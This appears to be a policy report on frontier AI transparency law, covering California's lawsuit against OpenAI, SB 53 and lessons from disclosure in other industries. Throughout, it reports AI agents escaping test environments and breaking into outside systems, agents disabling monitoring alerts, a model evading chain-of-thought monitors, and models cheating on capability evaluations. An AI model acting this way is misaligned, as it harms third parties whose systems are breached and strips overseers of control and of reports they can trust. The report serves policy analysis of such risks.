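California was more open about its next investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. His office described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

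On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, but deliberately removed their safeguards for testing and used a test environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other people's computers. The complaint says OpenAI learned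 that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The state also alleges a wider pattern of unauthorised access to software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. In another alleged incident, swarms of agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent could escape a test without breaking into anyone's system.

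The state says it still knows too little, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### The legal claims and the remedies

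The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's testing put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. OpenAI could answer that putting everyone at risk isn't the same as actually interfering with everyone's rights. The state would then have to connect a fairly small number of known intrusions to a danger to the public.

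Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would make the company adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations.

The lawsuit seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each customer who received a misleading assurance about safety. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court in 2022 treated individual misleading communications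 as separate violations and upheld about $302 million in penalties.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the company as saying that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

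Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their agents broke into outside systems. That supports OpenAI's complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The improvements OpenAI made after July may affect which orders a judge thinks are necessary, but they can't change what the company did before the attack.

The suit is also some evidence that California is willing to confront companies it depends on. AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a projected budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

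### Did the state use SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) and a public nuisance statute (Civil Code section 3494). Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening summary mentions SB 53. The penalties sought also suggest that the state is not making a separate claim under SB 53, since such a claim could have asked for up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the amount the state wants from each defendant.

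California has apparently not sued under SB 53, its own frontier AI law. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice.

The choice is surprising because parts of the complaint resemble an SB 53 case. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of the company's safety framework, breaking them would violate SB 53.

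Perhaps they didn't belong to it. OpenAI could also argue that its statements about its test environments concerned ordinary security, not catastrophic risk. An OES official had weakened the state's position on that point by telling legislators that the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

Another possible explanation is that Bonta chose the general laws to get the remedy he wanted. They let a court order OpenAI to change its testing, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. He can try to add claims later if discovery turns up evidence that OpenAI broke its framework.

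The case exposes a gap in SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use but doesn't require them to test models safely, so California had to rely on general law for that. The Act doesn't seem to have supplied much of the evidence either. Under an incident reporting law, the state should have learned about dozens of escaped agents without an investigation, but on OES's reading of the definition, few of those cases would have been reportable. OpenAI may have filed some reports confidentially, but the complaint presents the figure of 80 as a recent admission.

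A binding agreement with state officials may have offered another way to hold OpenAI to its promises. OpenAI signed it when it restructured in 2025, and it included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Such an agreement can contain duties that SB 53 lacks, but it binds only the company that signed it.

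### Enforcement elsewhere

States without a frontier AI law have acted too. In August 2026, 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then issued its own subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), under a state law against deceptive trade practices. The office announced the subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

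Florida had already combined claims of deception and public nuisance in a lawsuit about ChatGPT. It sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The case concerns harm to the chatbot's users, so it has little bearing on catastrophic risk, but its legal theory closely resembles California's.

The powers the European Commission gained in August go beyond fines. It can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information. California has no comparable power, so if a company answers a subpoena poorly, the state must ask a court to enforce it.

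The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet. The reported AI Office inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest it has come. Four months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, came in December 2025, about two years after it opened formal proceedings against X.

### Does legal exposure make companies less honest?

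Prosecutors can use a developer's own statements to show that it deceived people or knew about a danger. California contrasts OpenAI's reassurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring with what happened in July. It also cites nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

Some of the evidence in California's complaint against OpenAI comes from disclosures the company made after July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

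Four nonprofits took this further in a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes the former xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the developers' warnings at length and agrees with them. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and quotes the company's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

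A cautious company lawyer could read these complaints and advise executives to warn less, promise less and investigate fewer incidents. SB 53 has a good-faith exception, but the Unfair Competition Law has no equivalent. Under that law, the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the company meant it to. A developer could therefore face a lawsuit over an honest mistake that SB 53 excuses. It might argue that the exception should also protect it under the Unfair Competition Law, but that argument seems to be untested.

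Disclosing too little also carries legal risk. California criticises OpenAI for this, and the gap between 27 public incidents and 80 admitted ones strengthens the state's case. Publishing all 80 would have given the company a stronger answer to the charge of deception, but it would also have given the state more evidence of poor control.

OpenAI has kept disclosing incidents so far. On 16 September, after California opened its investigation, the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reports. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring came after the subpoena. This is weak evidence about the effect of lawsuits, because OpenAI was also under pressure from Congress and journalists, and nobody outside the company knows what it decided not to publish.

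The worry about candour is most serious for incident reports, because a company that investigates itself creates evidence against itself. American aviation law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages lawsuits, but lets the parties prove the underlying facts in other ways. Legislators could similarly stop prosecutors from using a prompt incident report as proof of liability, while letting them prove the same events from logs and testimony. False reassurances don't need that protection, because the threat of a lawsuit may make a company's statements more reliable by leading it to check its monitoring before telling the public that the monitoring works.

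## Is transparency a sound first step?

Supporters of transparency rules needn't believe that fines will frighten OpenAI. Their main argument is that a government should want disclosure whatever it later decides to do about AI. It has four premises:

- Governments know too little about frontier AI to regulate it well.
- Disclosure costs developers little compared with what is at stake.
- The information is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.
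- Disclosure rules leave governments free to adopt stricter rules later, or none.

People who accept all four premises can support the same disclosure law even if they disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. But the evidence is stronger for some of the premises than for others.

### How much are governments missing?

Dean Ball, then a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047. A few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, they published a joint proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They observed that the leading companies now rarely publish their most advanced research, so the public can't debate how to govern it. They thought a company might even build a world-changing system almost entirely in secret.

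Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures, as laws or as voluntary commitments:

- **New capabilities.** A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, but not how it achieved it.
- **Training goals.** It would publish the principles it trains a model to follow. Users could then tell intended behaviour from unintended, and outsiders could spot mistakes. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought people had a democratic right to know.
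- **Safety cases.** It would publish its argument for why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions. Scientists could criticise the argument, but no regulator would have to approve it.
- **Whistleblowers.** Employees would get protections modelled on those in SB 1047.

SB 53 delivers only part of this. It doesn't require early notice of new capabilities, published training goals or a safety case, and it protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have.

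California alleges a gap between OpenAI's public disclosures and its actual losses of control, which supports the claim that governments lack information. But the incidents of 2026 showed that better information alone isn't enough.

### Is disclosure really cheap?

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) goes furthest in arguing that transparency is a sound first step. It cites a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the rule but didn't object to the basic idea.

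Sending a disclosure by email costs almost nothing, but the tests and analysis behind it can be expensive. Frontier developers do much of that work anyway, so SB 53 could write existing practice into law at little expense. Supporters face a tradeoff, because disclosure rules are cheapest when they require documents that companies already produce, and governments learn the least from those rules. Requiring companies to log every escaped agent or run new tests would be more informative but also more expensive.

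Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53. As a rough illustration, if compliance took ten full-time staff, each earning the $557,000 a year that Ganz and Koch cite for engineers at Anthropic, it would cost about $5.6 million a year. That is 1.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about 0.014% for OpenAI at $40 billion.

SB 53's revenue test largely avoids a problem that critics of regulation often raise, that fixed costs like these protect big companies from smaller rivals. The costs are largest relative to revenue for a company that has just passed the threshold, and 1% of revenue is unlikely to ruin it. Conflicting state rules could cost more. Winter and Bullock accept that states need to harmonise their laws, and so far New York and Illinois have mostly copied California's text.

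Anthropic has an interest in the argument that transparency rules impose little burden. Its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* calls the company's proposed disclosure framework a "practical first step" that could help policymakers decide whether to regulate further. Anthropic already publishes most of the documents the framework would require, so such a rule would mainly burden competitors that publish less. The argument may still be right, but a company's support for a rule it would barely have to change to follow is weak evidence that the rule is sufficient.

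### Does it help whether AI moves quickly or slowly?

The best evidence that it does is a joint statement from two groups with very different forecasts. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the five together, and in November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk.

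They still disagree widely about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Even so, both groups endorse five measures. The table compares them with the law in late 2026.

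| What both groups endorse | How far the law goes |
|---|---|
| A requirement that frontier developers be transparent about their safety measures | California requires this of large developers; New York will from 2027 and Illinois from 2028 |
| Regular safety evaluations by independent auditors, during training and at the end of it | Illinois's audits will check compliance, not whether a model is safe; the EU Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
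| Stronger whistleblower protections | California protects some reports of lawful dangers, but only from covered employees |
| Safe harbours for independent researchers | SB 53 has none |
| Detailed reports on how and why developers believe their systems are safe to use | The EU Code requires this argument, but developers send it to the AI Office; California requires only summaries of risk assessments |

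Both groups also want governments to build technical expertise and the public to learn quickly about safety incidents, evaluation results and capability trends.

The main concern in *AI 2027* is that a company could automate its own research in secret. The most important advances could then happen before anyone outside the company knew about them. *AI 2027* also argues that solving alignment is essential, because other means of control would probably fail against superhuman systems. Outsiders would need to see whether a company's alignment methods were working.

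Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI will lead to superintelligence, because they expect obstacles outside the laboratory to slow it down. They put more weight on controlling how people deploy AI, and designing those controls requires knowing how systems fail in use. They also consider benchmark scores a poor guide to practical ability, which makes incident reports and detailed evaluations more valuable. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and disclosure would help them find out whether it is.

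Five forecasters don't represent everyone who works on AI, though Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* also names Yoshua Bengio as a supporter of greater transparency. A bigger limitation is that the forecasters endorsed more than any American state has enacted, so their agreement doesn't show that SB 53 is enough.

A measure can also be useful under both forecasts but adequate under only one. If AI develops gradually, legislators can spend several years learning from reports before deciding what to do. If strong AGI arrives in 2030, Illinois's first audits will start only two years beforehand. People who expect rapid progress also sometimes mean much more by transparency. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, which assumes a deal between the United States and China to keep AI development safe, considers who should see algorithmic secrets and have real-time access to data centres.

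### Does it keep later choices open?

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which a government avoids heavy regulation for now while it collects information, hires experts and prepares to regulate competently if it has to. They argue that rules written too early tend to be wrong and hard to remove. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run.

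Waiting also closes off choices. Once a developer has published a model's weights, governments cannot recall every copy by passing a law later. Businesses that have come to depend on AI agents will resist limits on those agents. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if serious dangers appear, but a government would have to recognise when that had happened early enough to use the powers it had prepared.

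Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government able to regulate will do so whether or not it needs to. Bullock (2026) admits he can't rule this out, but replies that if rapid progress leads the public to demand regulation, companies may prefer a government that knows what it is doing.

Winter and Bullock also recommend spending almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping options open. That is at least arguable for money, given how much they think is at stake. But political capital runs out, and a legislator who uses it to pass a disclosure bill may have little left for anything stronger.

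### What happened when other industries had to disclose?

The most celebrated success is restaurant grading in Los Angeles County. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the scores. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens, and a month later the county voted to require restaurants to post their inspection results in the window as a letter grade.

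Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the change. They estimated that the cards raised scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. An A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Before the cards, revenue hadn't responded to hygiene scores.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that the hospital finding came up in 61% of the adoption debates it identified, and shows that the finding didn't hold up. Southern California had been hit by the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, so illness there was falling anyway. Applying Jin and Leslie's method to neighbouring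 counties that hadn't changed their grading produced the same "effect".

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness in Los Angeles had fallen sharply compared with central and northern California. They conceded that it had not fallen significantly more than in the rest of southern California, where they suggested Los Angeles's rule might also have improved hygiene. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned that explanation in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, and the outbreak seems a simpler one.

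This also matters for the inspection scores, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to rule out the possibility that inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the scores or the revenue. Grading probably changed where people ate, but it is less certain that it made kitchens cleaner. In New York City, however, Salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), though other changes in the city could have contributed.

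**Toxic chemicals.** The Toxics Release Inventory resembles AI disclosure more closely, because most of the people at risk are not the company's customers. Since the late 1980s, American manufacturers have had to report each year how much of each listed chemical every plant releases. They use a standard form, and the data go into a public database. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) says that most environmental groups took little interest at first, because disclosure seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties.

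Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. The fall slowed from 37% in the first five years to 10% in the next five, partly because companies made the cheap changes first. Disclosure wasn't the only cause. Congress tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990. Three pulp and paper plants accounted for 40% of the fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because of weak demand, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement.

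The data make it hard to separate these causes. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* notes that only plants covered by the rule report, so researchers can't see what would have happened without it. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) examines the exemption for plants that use less than a set amount of a chemical. A plant that drops just below that amount stops reporting, and all its remaining releases disappear from the total. Reports under AI laws with compute thresholds could mislead in the same way. Reported releases fell another 21% between 2014 and 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

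Some incident reports are more useful if they stay confidential, as in aviation. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. NASA can't punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives penalties for an accidental violation that someone reports within ten days. California's incident reporting rules give developers no such protection. Because reporting to NASA is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

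In 1963 a lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. The US Surgeon General didn't reach that conclusion until 1988, and the public learned of the memo only after a leak in 1994. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry's suppression of research limited consumers' choices and undermined stronger state laws. A protected whistleblower could have revealed the memo 30 years earlier, but a disclosure rule like SB 53's might not have exposed it, because the rule requires summaries of formal risk assessments and the memo was a lawyer's private opinion.

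### When does disclosure change behaviour?

Disclosure worked best where people could understand the information and act on it. A diner can read a restaurant's letter grade in a second and walk to the one next door. The chemical data were much harder to use until 1998, twelve years after Congress passed the law. That year the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that had cost about $450,000 to build. Users could enter a postcode, see the local polluters and send a ready-made fax to a company's president. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned its members that they would have to cut releases further.

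Badly designed disclosure can backfire. Ho and colleagues cite research that found report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. Some hospitals will turn away the sickest people if doing so improves their scores. Similarly, an AI developer could look safer by avoiding the tests its model is most likely to fail.

AI safety documents are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. The Future of Life Institute's grades are the closest equivalent to the hygiene grades that restaurants post in their windows. But even a perfectly clear grade would put less pressure on AI companies than on restaurants, because a diner who ignores a C grade risks his own health, while a business that picks a cheaper, riskier model mostly endangers other people. Disclosure about catastrophic risk will therefore probably have to work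 more through legislators, regulators, insurers and employees than through customers.

### Could disclosure do harm or break the law?

Publishing details of a dangerous capability might help someone misuse it. The usual solution is to redact the public version and send the full version to the government, as Winter and Bullock recommend. They add that most state agencies can't handle such material securely, so they would give that job to the federal government. Ball and Kokotajlo would have developers announce only that they had reached a capability, though rivals would still learn that it is achievable. They suggested letting a federal body make the announcement without naming the company, but there are so few companies at the frontier that people would probably guess which one it was.

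American developers could also argue that disclosure laws violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision of 1985, a state may require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found that parts of two of the state's disclosure laws probably violated the First Amendment. One required social media companies to explain how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, and the other required online businesses to assess how their products might harm children.

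The date of an incident is a fact, but whether a model could cause a catastrophe is partly a matter of opinion. SB 53 is in a fairly good legal position because developers describe their approach in their own words. No court appears to have ruled on this question. A law that required a full safety case would be more informative but easier to challenge in court.

A third worry is that people will mistake disclosure for safety. A long technical report on a company's website can look like proof that somebody has checked the model. Dietary supplements raise a similar problem, and American sellers who make certain health claims must state that the Food and Drug Administration hasn't evaluated those claims. Legislators could require a similar statement at the top of every transparency report at no cost, and in California it would be accurate to say that the government hasn't evaluated the model.

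### Do weak rules delay stronger ones?

Once legislators have passed a transparency law, they can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and companies can say that the law needs time to work. If these claims stalled further legislation after SB 53, disclosure would have been a poor first step even if every report were excellent.

Illinois is the best evidence against this. Just over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53, Governor Pritzker signed a law that combined California's duties with annual independent audits. Winter and Bullock describe audits as the natural next step after disclosure rules. But they want auditors to judge both whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether the company follows them, and Illinois only requires auditors to check that the company follows them.

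SB 53 had little to do with the audits, however. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025, before Senator Wiener expanded SB 53, that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits. Illinois kept the audits, but New York's final law has none. New York also dropped its rule on distilled models to match California's wording. So California's law gave Illinois a text to build on, but it also gave New York a reason to weaken its bill.

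Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill a year earlier, so without SB 53 California might still have no frontier AI law. Winter and Bullock argue similarly that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so its supporters lose nothing by backing disclosure in the meantime. That is true only if the disclosure law does not prevent a stronger one from passing later.

Congress could stop states from going further. If it had made SB 53's duties the exclusive national standard in early 2026, Illinois could not have required audits, whereas a national minimum would have let it do so. Bullock lists avoiding premature and overly broad federal limits on state laws among the ways to keep options open. It may be the most important one for anyone who supports transparency as a first step.

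## What can transparency not do for more capable systems?

Even if every frontier developer filed complete and honest reports on time, a company could still describe a serious danger and proceed anyway. It could also miss the danger, or report it only after using the model internally for months. Its rivals abroad wouldn't have to report or change anything. These problems get worse as AI systems become more capable, and better disclosure would fix only some of them.

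### A company can disclose a danger and carry on

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, which SB 53 didn't require because Astra was still an internal model.

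On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first model OpenAI had judged to do so. In one expert assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these monitors might also interrupt legitimate tasks. When OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it didn't refuse doesn't show how often a real attacker would succeed, because further safeguards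 operate outside the model.

The main restraint was OpenAI's own framework, which calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, both during development and before release. SB 53 makes such a framework binding. But OpenAI set the threshold, decided that Astra had reached it and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It didn't need the state's agreement. OpenAI's interest in avoiding another incident like the one involving Hugging Face was also a restraint.

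The disclosure was about as good as anyone could ask for. It gave the public 27 days' warning before the release and gave other companies some time to tighten their defences. A Californian official who thought the release was a mistake could have asked OpenAI questions, but SB 53 gave them no power to delay it.

### Developers can't report what they don't know

Developers supervise AI agents partly by having another model read their chain of thought. OpenAI relies on this method, but its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that Astra's chain of thought was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than its predecessor's had been. When OpenAI tested Astra by instructing it to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI added that its evidence came largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

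This may not be limited to one model. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, though they call their measures imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from testing models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

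A risk report is only as accurate as the monitoring behind it. Suppose a company's monitors flag three sabotage attempts in a quarter. If they catch 90% of attempts, the true number is probably three or four, but if they catch 30%, it is more like ten. The company would report three incidents either way, and it can only estimate the catch rate. It usually does so by telling a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitors notice, but a model that misbehaved without being told to might do it differently.

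Good safety results also become harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags, so this drop alone can't show how much better Astra behaves. Some of the improvement is probably real, because OpenAI also ran tests that looked at what the models did. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But that result would also be harder to interpret if Astra recognised that it was being tested.

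None of this requires dishonesty, and SB 53's good-faith exception could protect a company whose reasonable reassurances turned out to be badly wrong.

### Reports can arrive too late

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a human would need to do them. In its original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. The table compares this trend with one half as fast.

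| Interval | Example | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's deadline for incident reports | 1.1 times | 1.04 times |
| 3 months | California's summaries of internal-use risk | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | Illinois's audits; California's minimum framework review | 8 times | 2.8 times |

On the faster trend, a company whose best model can do 16 hours' work (two working days) when it files one quarterly summary would have a model that can do 27 hours' work by the next. A year after the first summary, its best model could do 128 hours' work, or more than three working weeks. If an auditor spent several months on a report, the company would probably have more capable models by the time the report was finished.

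Being able to complete tasks that are eight times longer doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous, and the trend itself is uncertain. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's latest update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

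The tasks are also skewed towards work that a computer can mark automatically. METR's update added some that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

### Much of the risk may come before release

Reporting intervals matter most for unreleased models. By the time California's transparency report is due, a developer's own staff may have used the model for months. The attack on Hugging Face happened during such a period. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded from the attack that some of the most dangerous behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing.

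A model used only inside the company can also change the future by helping to build its successor. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. OpenAI is pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with little human help, but admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there.

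The best outside evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

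If AI progress doubles in speed, a quarterly summary has to cover as much progress as used to take six months, and a yearly audit has to cover two years' worth.

With its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic published an acceleration of 1.7 times on its own index of benchmark results. METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump.

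However, readers can't properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may interpret the policy differently.

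In a joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams warn that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic because it would hinder oversight and coordination. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists recursive self-improvement among the problems that California still has to respond to.

### Rivals don't have to follow

California can demand documents from companies that do business there. It has no practical way to get them from a company that trains and uses a model entirely inside China, and a full report from OpenAI doesn't slow that company down.

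Competition also affects what developers at home build. Reports in September that Astra used a new design worried several AI safety experts, according to Fortune (2026). They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Disclosure would let outsiders see such a shift, but a company that kept its models easy to monitor could still lose customers to one that didn't.

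Some disclosures might speed up a race between AI developers. Anthropic said it had removed information from METR's report because it could help other developers advance faster. That reason is convenient for the company, but it is also plausible, because the facts a government would most need to judge how quickly AI can improve itself are often the ones a rival would most like to know.

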